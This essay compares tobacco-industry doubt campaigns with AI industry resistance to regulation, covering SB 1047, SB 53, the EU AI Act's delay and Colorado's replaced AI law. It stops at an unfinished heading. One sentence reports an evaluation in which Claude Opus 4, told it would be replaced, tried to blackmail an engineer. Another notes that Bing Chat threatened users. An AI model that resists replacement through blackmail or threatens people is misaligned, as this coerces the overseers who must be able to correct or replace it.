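An outsider who needs a company's permission to examine its product cannot easily contradict what the company says about it. Companies resisting a rule have used that advantage to make three different claims: that nobody has proved the harm, that the subject is too technical for lawmakers, and that nobody could carry out the rule as written. Letters opposing AI bills often combine these claims, although each needs a different answer. More research can show whether a product is harmful, and a legislature that lacks expertise can hire experts. If a rule is unworkable, legislators have to redraft it, because more research on the harm will not make it workable.

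Technical complexity also makes false statements harder to detect. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of seeing why an AI model gives a particular answer. Researchers who work on the problem said publicly that nobody had solved it, but a committee member without a technical adviser could not have known whom to believe.

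### How cigarette makers manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is the deliberate exaggeration of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The best-documented case began in December 1953, when the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. British and American studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and a new experiment had just shown that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice caused tumours. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they denied there was any proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to fund research into the question.

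The companies kept that promise, which is why the campaign worked. Their research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, gave hundreds of millions of dollars to scientists at respectable universities. Much of the money went to subjects such as heredity and viruses, where the findings were unlikely to embarrass a cigarette company. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway write that the companies gained friendly experts to put before juries and journalists, and a permanent reason to say that research was continuing. The companies never had to show that cigarettes were safe, because as long as the matter seemed unsettled, smokers who didn't want to quit and legislators who didn't want a fight could wait for the next study.

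The companies' files show that their scientists did not share this doubt. In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three British industry scientists toured American laboratories and tobacco companies in 1958 and reported that, with one exception, everyone they had met believed smoking caused the disease. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" when describing the strategy in 1969.

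Congress did not require a health warning on cigarette packets until 1965, fifteen years after the first large studies linking smoking to cancer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who was still advising Congress that year to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Oreskes and Conway trace the same use of doubt through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming, which sometimes involved the same people. The physicist Frederick Seitz, for instance, ran a research programme for R.J. Reynolds before he became a prominent critic of climate science.

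The tobacco companies' doubt was dishonest because it contradicted what they knew. No similar gap has come to light between what AI developers know and what they say about catastrophic risk. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas no cigarette executive in 1954 made a comparable statement about cigarettes. Developers that fight a bill therefore tend to argue that lawmakers have chosen the wrong rule. Investors are more likely to argue that the danger is hypothetical, as Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz did in a 2024 post that Casper and colleagues quote.

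### Can a demand for evidence stop people finding it?

Casper and colleagues were responding to a growing number of calls for "evidence-based AI policy". In one of these, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers proposed that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before legislators adopt "highly committal policy" to deal with it. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but object that a high enough standard can prevent anyone from collecting it.

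They argue that a legislature relying on existing evidence sees a skewed sample. Developers know most about their models and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but will struggle to catch the subtler associations that affect how it describes people. And a dangerous system may have an excellent record until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful launches. If the legislature also refuses to require disclosure until someone has proved harm, the evidence remains incomplete.

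They argue that the solution is to treat substantive rules and process rules differently. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a system; in food law, an example is a ban on an ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer goes about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner. They list fifteen measures meant to produce evidence, including registering the largest models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States one, a government AI safety institute.

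They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not list. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms. Omitting these ties is a serious lapse in an article about policy, though it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the drawbacks of process rules. They see the main one as some companies having to fill in more forms than the regulator intended, a risk they call "practically negligible". Cigarette testing is a counterexample. In 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission began measuring tar and nicotine with a smoking machine, and companies soon printed the ratings in their advertisements. This was a mild process rule, since it banned nothing and gave consumers information. But smokers of "light" brands inhaled more deeply than the machine did and covered the ventilation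 holes with their fingers. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the switch to low-tar cigarettes had benefited public health. The commission withdrew its guidance on the test in 2008, after official ratings had for four decades reassured people who might otherwise have quit.

A premature rule can thus target the wrong thing even if it only requires disclosure. The risk is greatest when the rule prescribes one measure and the public mistakes a good score for safety. Current tests of AI models could easily mislead the public in this way, because developers train their models with popular tests in mind. Requiring a company to hand over whatever it has found, or to report an accident, is much less risky because it does not commit the regulator to any particular measure.

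### Who pays for the research?

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how a technology company can distort the scientific record without fraud. It can suppress its own findings. In 2025 four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they alleged showed the company doing this with research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. A company can also withhold data from researchers it doesn't trust, or sue those who collect it without permission. Or it can seek out and fund only scientists whose honest methods happen to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. Those scientists' careers prosper, and they go on to edit the journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection", and it is the hardest of these practices to police because everyone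 involved may be acting in good faith.

Some of their examples are weaker than they look. They note that Meta researchers accepted a lenient statistical threshold (*p* < 0.1) in a paper on the benefits of Facebook, but a much stricter one in a later study of the 2020 election. In the later study, people who left Facebook cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. The *p*-value after correction was 0.076, which missed the study's limit of 0.05 but would have met the lenient threshold. However, the first paper dates from 2010 and the second from 2024, and standards tightened across the field in between. The comparison shows that the choice of threshold can determine whether a result counts as significant, but it does not show that Meta chose each threshold to suit itself.

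Most of the firm numbers concern social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in leading journals for recent links to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found links in 49 per cent of the articles, but the links were visible to readers in only 20 per cent. Articles about why people share false headlines had more industry links than the rest, and articles about how platforms themselves behave had fewer. This pattern would be expected if company money draws attention towards users and away from products, though companies may also just find it easier to collaborate on studies of headlines. A past joint paper with a company employee counts as a link, so the 49 per cent figure measures contact with industry, not the rate of bias.

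Estimates of industry's financial involvement in AI research depend heavily on what one counts. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Companies had funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022, when the data end. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half. The company figures are a lower bound, because a paper by a company's own staff may acknowledge no funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier finding that 59 per cent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

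AI developers influence research more through control of their models than through funding. A university scientist could buy cigarettes and paint mice with the tar, but outside researchers need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model. Still, the industry's influence has not suppressed bad news or silenced critics, as tobacco companies hoped theirs would. AI companies publish findings that a tobacco lawyer would have kept secret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model, told that an engineer would soon replace it, tried to blackmail him over an affair. Birhane and colleagues observe that technology companies sponsor the main academic conferences on the harms of algorithms, yet their own paper criticizing the industry appeared at one of those conferences.

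### What businesses put in writing

If companies were using their technical knowledge to overwhelm regulators, their formal submissions should show it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for evidence of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, then compared the citations of different types of commenter, holding comment length equal.

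Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from any other kind of organisation. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many, and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do little to support the idea of capture through information, and they note that the pattern is at odds with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

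The second point needs care because an engineer who explains how a company tests its models is providing evidence even without a footnote, and the business category covers far more than AI developers. The study also cannot show whether any comment changed a decision. But it weakens the popular view that industry wins by overwhelming officials with science. A company that only wants to raise doubt doesn't need many references, and it can make its case in private meetings, which a count of references misses.

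### SB 1047: which objections were sound?

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made all three claims. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have set a de facto national standard and that the technology industry lobbied intensely to defeat it. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Other opponents argued that nobody could comply. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company World Labs, warned in August 2024 that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would devastate open-source development. That objection had been sound for the original text, which made no exception for copies that others had downloaded, but by August amendments had limited the requirement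 to copies under the developer's control.

Some objections were wrong. The start-up investor Y Combinator claimed developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the bill's criminal penalty applied to people who knowingly lied to the state, and the legislature removed even that. Opponents also said the bill would crush start-ups. Wiener answered that its cost thresholds, including one of \$10 million for adapting an existing model, spared most of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

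In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's focus on model size. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and that it did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

The point about size soon looked stronger. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, the basis of a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. A standard estimate puts the computation needed for training at six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) that it learns from. For V3 this gives

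6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

SB 1047 set its initial threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Within three months of the bill's veto, a very capable model had appeared that used about a thirtieth of that amount.

This is a good argument against a permanent threshold, but SB 1047 did not have one. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to change by regulation which models the law covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the later bill. Newsom wrote that "adaptability is critical", but his veto prevented the creation of the board that could have updated the law's coverage.

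His point about high-risk settings was weaker. It makes sense for software that screens job applicants, where the danger depends on the use, but little sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the attacker chooses the setting.

### From the veto to SB 53

Li was one of three academics who led the review that Newsom had asked for. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill, but its advice undercut the demand for proof on which the veto had partly relied. They wrote that good policy draws on "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", including simulations and the history of other industries. They called thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outside experts test models,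 that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents. Citing the history of tobacco, they argued that policymakers need to see what companies learn about their own products.

Five of the report's contributors, including Li and the lead writer Rishi Bommasani, had signed the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticized. In the report, they recommended "evidence-generating policy", which is very close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for. The two camps disagreed mainly about how much proof a legislature needs before it restricts what a company may release, and had never disagreed much about reporting duties.

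Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report into law, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It differs from the vetoed bill on almost every point that would have constrained a developer.

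| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish a summary of their own risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Required every year | Not required; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Changing which models the law covers | A state board, by regulation | A state department advises; the legislature must pass a new law |
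| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat | \$1 million per violation |

An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030 and set the maximum penalty at \$10 million. According to the Assembly committee, legislators dropped the audits and cut the penalty to meet opponents' concerns. The law's threshold for large developers is \$500 million in annual revenue, and for a company that just reaches it, the reduced maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

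California still gained some protections from SB 53. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about how it does so. The law protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general. The state's emergency office receives regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally. These rules place little burden on honest companies, and Anthropic, which had only cautiously endorsed the amended SB 1047, supported SB 53.

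Giving up control over releases in exchange for information is reasonable if the information arrives, but SB 53's definition of a reportable incident puts that in doubt. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the files of its trained parameters, counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, whereas SB 1047 covered the theft itself. Aviation became safe partly because pilots report near misses, and a state that waits for casualties will learn of the danger late. SB 53 also keeps the old threshold of computing power, although according to its own findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), smaller models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

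### Opening the files

For forty years, tobacco's critics argued without seeing what the companies knew. That began to change in 1994, when Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received copied documents that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had taken from a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. That year, Minnesota also sued the industry and demanded its files. The companies had placed some of their research under lawyers, which let them claim legal privilege, but the court ordered thousands of those documents released too. The settlement of May 1998 opened roughly 33 million pages to the public. That November, a settlement with 46 states required the companies to put their documents online and close the Council for Tobacco Research.

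The documents ended the argument over whether the companies' doubt had been honest. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler relied on them when she ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. But they became public 44 years after the "Frank Statement", and only because prosecutors and private lawyers had spent years forcing their release. Their effect on smoking is also hard to separate from that of the price rises and advertising limits that followed the settlements.

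The remedy only works if a company has kept records. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later sway a jury. Lawsuits can therefore lead companies to keep fewer records. The Meta employees who went to Congress said the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality headsets. Casper and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to document risks, so that keeping no record is no longer the safe choice. SB 53 goes some way towards this. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must keep the full version for five years, and a court could obtain it.

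### Keeping the industry out of health policy

In 2000 an expert committee led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner also used the files to show that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization (WHO), partly through consultants who hid whom they worked for. In 2003 governments adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Its Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, make those meetings public, refuse partnerships and keep industry staff off the bodies that set policy.

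Governments unevenly apply the tobacco convention's limits on industry influence. Several of its more than 180 parties are in the tobacco business themselves. In China, the same state organisation runs the cigarette monopoly and helps to carry out the treaty. Japan's finance ministry holds about a third of Japan Tobacco. The Philippines restricted officials' contact with the industry in 2010, although an earlier law had given the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco rules. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which campaign groups compile from public reports, covered 90 countries in 2023 and recorded interference in all of them. More governments had got worse since the previous edition than had improved. The compilers are not neutral, but they have little reason to understate their own side's success.

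Article 5.3 has nonetheless changed what officials have to justify. A health minister who takes a cigarette company's sponsorship now breaks a treaty commitment, and local campaigners can point that out. The article's effect on smoking is hard to isolate because countries that apply it strictly also tend to have high tobacco taxes and advertising bans.

### Turning the deception into the message

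The "truth" campaign has better evidence behind it. Florida started it in 1998 with money from its settlement with the tobacco industry, and a foundation created by the national settlement took it nationwide in 2000. Earlier advertisements had warned teenagers that smoking would kill them, while "truth" told them, often by quoting the companies, that executives were lying to them. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each American whom smoking killed that day.

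In Florida, the share of middle-school pupils who smoked fell from 18.5 to 11.1 per cent in two years, and among high-school pupils from 27.4 to 22.6 per cent. Prices were also rising, so these figures overstate the effect of the advertisements. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared parts of the country where the national campaign had bought different amounts of airtime, allowing for cigarette prices and other differences. Youth smoking nationally fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002, and they attributed about 22 per cent of the decline to the campaign. This was 1.6 percentage points, or around 300,000 fewer young smokers. Some of the researchers worked for the foundation that ran the campaign, which is a reason for caution. But smoking fell most where the advertisements had run most, as one would expect if they worked.

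Philip Morris was running its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", which never mentioned the industry's conduct. An earlier study by Farrelly's group found that it left teenagers with a more favourable view of tobacco companies. Exposing the industry's deception seems to have helped the foundation's campaign work, and the industry apparently thought so too. Lorillard, another cigarette maker, sued the foundation for vilifying it and lost in 2006.

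AI safety advocates cannot simply copy the "Truth" campaign, which asked each teenager to make one choice. A teenager who refused a cigarette was immediately better off, but someone who stops using a chatbot does nothing to reduce the risk from a model that a company is training. The campaign could also expose a proven deception using documents that the courts had already released. Without such documents, advocates who accuse AI companies of behaving like Big Tobacco are asking the public to trust them.

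### Would a firewall work for AI?

An AI version of Article 5.3 that barred most contact with the industry would leave officials knowing less than they do now. To find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, a government has to get the model from its developer, and many of the people best able to test it work for an AI company or recently left one. A health ministry needs nothing from tobacco companies to raise the cigarette tax. Most governments also want AI companies to grow, whereas tobacco control aims to shrink the industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an absolute firewall for similar reasons, even for social media.

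A narrower barrier is practical, and medicine already has one. Drug companies run most trials of their own products, but they have to register the trials in advance and submit the data to a regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug. In AI, developers would supply access and information, and people with no stake in the outcome would choose the tests and judge the results. The transparency part of Article 5.3 would carry over easily, because governments can publish a list of meetings between ministers and AI companies without losing access to expertise.

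The main obstacle is money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast the \$43.8 billion Meta spent on research and development in 2024 with the \$267 million the US government spent on misinformation research over four years. The comparison overstates the gap, since most of Meta's budget goes on building products, but a public body that cannot match industry salaries will keep losing its testers to the companies they test. Voluntary disclosure will not make up for this loss, since many of the social media researchers did not disclose their industry ties.

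A strict firewall would also have kept Fei-Fei Li out of California's review. She had opposed SB 1047 and had her own company, World Labs, to protect. Yet she co-led a report that supported most of what SB 53 went on to require, and her record made it hard for the industry to dismiss the report as the work of alarmists. The state needed her expertise, and it could have disclosed her company on the report's title page, which lists only her Stanford affiliation.

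## How does postponement weaken a rule, and what has ended it?

Newsom's expert review delayed an AI safety law in California for a year, and then the state passed one. Many postponed rules do worse. An opponent who asks for more time can admit that the problem is real, and so sounds more reasonable than one who denies it. Lamb and his co-authors catalogued arguments of this kind about climate change.

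### What a resister gains from time

Before a legislature adopts a rule, opponents can ask for another study or consultation. After adoption, they can try to postpone its effective date. They can also weaken the rule while officials and committees write its details, so that it takes effect on time but without its most demanding parts.

The longer a rule's adoption is delayed, the more jobs and investment it would disrupt, because companies keep hiring, building and signing customers under the old arrangement. Opponents can then cite that disruption as a reason to wait longer. Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which alarm about a problem gives way to boredom once people learn what a solution would cost.

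A late start date gives a new government time to cancel a rule before it takes effect. In 1977 the US transport secretary ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, beginning with the 1982 models. Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, and in 1981 his administration postponed the rule and then cancelled it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the regulator had not given adequate reasons for the cancellation, and remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Even so, airbags became compulsory in all new American cars only with the 1998 models. A court can demand reasons from an agency that drops a rule, but a legislature can usually postpone its own law without giving any. In both of the AI cases below, legislators postponed the rules.

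Dilution is the hardest of these tactics to campaign against, because it happens in documents that few voters will ever read.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its provisions starting at different dates over three years. Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began on 2 August 2025. The Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which a developer can sign to show how it complies. Independent experts drafted the code, and nearly a thousand participants commented on it.

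The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that every signatory would have to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was narrowing a law they had already agreed to.

This diluted the code, but there was a case for it. The four risks still compulsory were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only a few developers can do much about these, whereas other European laws already prohibit discrimination. The final code also kept a demanding requirement that outside experts test the riskiest models. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified testers and finds none.

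The code was also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the final text on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. Companies could fairly complain that they had little time to prepare, although the Commission could not fine them under these rules until August 2026.

### From "no pause" to a sixteen-month delay

A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied the next day: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a pause in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus.

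European politics had changed since Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. Elections that June moved Parliament to the right, and in September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report that partly blamed regulation for Europe's weak competitiveness. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had not yet taken effect, so few companies had finished complying and most citizens would not notice losing the protections.

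The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a law firm's summary. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is in force. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The main dates are now these:

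| Rule | Old start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
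| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 | New rule |

The companies got less than they asked for, since the delay is shorter than two years and does not affect general-purpose models. But the sixteen-month delay can permanently exempt products that enter the market during it. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The European Union text confirms that this exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling it unchanged, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply. Frequent updates will end the exemption for some software, and systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

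Reopening the Act also let legislators change its content. They moved AI in machinery from the main regime to machinery law, where the Commission must write similar requirements by August 2028. They softened the duty to train staff, so employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. They also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code of practice and make it valid across the EU. Developers can still rely on the code to show compliance, but only an official technical standard gives them a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates.

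Advocates also gained from the reopening. In January 2026, while Parliament was considering the proposal, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were producing large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The final text bans systems that make such images without consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Legislators went from proposal to ban within a year, probably because the scandal was still fresh.

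### Were the rules ready to start?

The best argument for the delay is that companies did not yet know what they would have to do to comply. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which technical standards are supposed to define. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament timeline, the standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Some member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A large company could have hired lawyers to guess at the requirements, but a firm with twenty employees would have struggled.

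This is a good reason for a delay, but it creates a bad incentive. Companies supply many of the experts who write European standards, and the regulated industry can benefit when the work runs late. Nobody has shown that there was deliberate stalling. A law also doesn't always need standards before it can take effect. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in 2018 with official guidance but no harmonised standards, although many small firms found it hard to follow.

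Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started soon after the Commission declared the standards ready. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that the proposal already contained the dates of December 2027 and August 2028. These were the latest possible start dates, and legislators made them the actual ones. The change gave companies certainty and took away the public's chance of an earlier start. But it also means that another delay to the standards will not move the deadline unless legislators vote again.

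Delay does little for people who think the Act is a bad law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She has a point, because a duty that is excessive in 2026 will still be excessive in December 2027. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to finish the standards or correct the rule.

### How far do models move in sixteen months?

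Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that pace continues, the longer European delay corresponds to

14 × 16/12 ≈ 19 points

and the twelve-month delay to 14 points. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. The longer delay is therefore worth nearly the whole distance between those two models. Measured from August 2024, when the Act came into force, to December 2027, the wait is forty months, or about 47 points.

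Companies will be able to build hiring or credit systems on much stronger models before the high-risk duties apply. Standards committees also have a hard job, because a test they design at the start of a delay may be too easy by the end.

The 19 points measure performance on tests, not a loss of safety in Europe, and a more capable model may make fewer mistakes in screening job applicants. Many high-risk systems are simple statistical programs that the index doesn't cover. The delay also doesn't change the duties on the most advanced models, so the 19 points don't represent unregulated frontier AI. Some duties, such as keeping records and having a person supervise the system, make as much sense for a weak model as for a strong one.

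### Colorado postponed its AI law, then replaced it

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad American state law on AI on 17 May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using such systems also had to run risk management programmes and assess the systems' effects. Polis invited opponents to reopen the law on the day he signed it. He signed "with reservations", and Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he asked industry and others to use the time before the start date to "fine tune the provisions".

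An attempt to amend Colorado's AI Act failed in spring 2025, and Polis put the subject before a special session that August. More than 150 lobbyists worked on it, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that legislators, consumer groups and part of the industry had the framework of a deal on a Sunday night. The deal collapsed on Monday morning, mainly over how far companies should be liable when their systems discriminate. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had written the original law, then changed his bill so that it only postponed the law. Another sponsor, Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road". The new start date was 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

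Business Law Today argued that the big technology companies had not won, because the Act was still law, but it remained law for less than nine more months.

In March 2026 Polis published a plan to drop the bias audits and rely on notices to consumers. On 9 April xAI sued, arguing the law violated freedom of speech by making developers build the state's views on diversity into their products. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April as part of the federal campaign against state AI laws. The department claimed the law denied equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity.

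On the day the Justice Department stepped in, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined it and xAI in asking the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might soon change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that three days later a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. According to the motion, as quoted by Mondaq, Weiser would not enforce the Act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing the rules for it.

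The replacement then moved quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that senators introduced the bill on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company sixty days to fix any fixable violation before suing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) points out that xAI's case could delay the start again.

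In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, lists what was removed from the law: the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Their removal matters because a notice tells one rejected applicant that software was involved, but only someone who examines many decisions can see that the software keeps rejecting people of a certain age or race.

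Polis had wanted the rewrite for two years, so the lawsuit did not start it, but it probably weakened the advocates' bargaining position. Until April they could refuse a bad deal because the strict law would take effect on 30 June if the talks failed. The court order removed that threat. The lopsided votes suggest that the old law had few defenders left by then, and Rodriguez himself told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

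The law's critics had real grievances. According to Pluribus News, Polis complained in 2024 about a "complex compliance regime" with only narrow exceptions for small firms that use AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned Polis that legal and compliance costs could keep small businesses from using tools that help them compete with larger ones. The law excused many employers with fewer than fifty staff from the risk programmes and assessments, but they still had to work out whether they qualified.

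Business groups are now asking for more time under the weaker law too. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber for duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. If Colorado publishes those rules in December 2026, the duties would start nearly two years after the original date. The request has some merit, because companies would otherwise get the final rules only shortly before they have to follow them, and Weiser's promise to pursue only "egregious and intentional violations" will not bind the successor elected in November. Crenshaw also offered a compromise of staged dates, with the most important duties starting first.

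### The case for waiting

Some opponents think legislatures should leave new technologies alone until existing law has clearly failed. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that early rules can lock in immature designs and protect established firms, because legislators must guess where a technology is going. Agencies then struggle to correct a wrong guess, since changing a rule takes years of procedure. He would rather let courts apply general laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination to each new case.

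Colorado's replacement goes some way towards this, because it sets out how courts should divide the blame between developers and users of AI under existing discrimination law. This approach works best where victims know they were harmed and can sue, and works badly for a disaster that no court could compensate. The case for it is also a case against passing a law, and gives little support to passing one and then repeatedly delaying it. Companies in Colorado spent two years preparing for duties that never applied, while consumers got no protection.

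### How governments got the ozone treaty past its opponents

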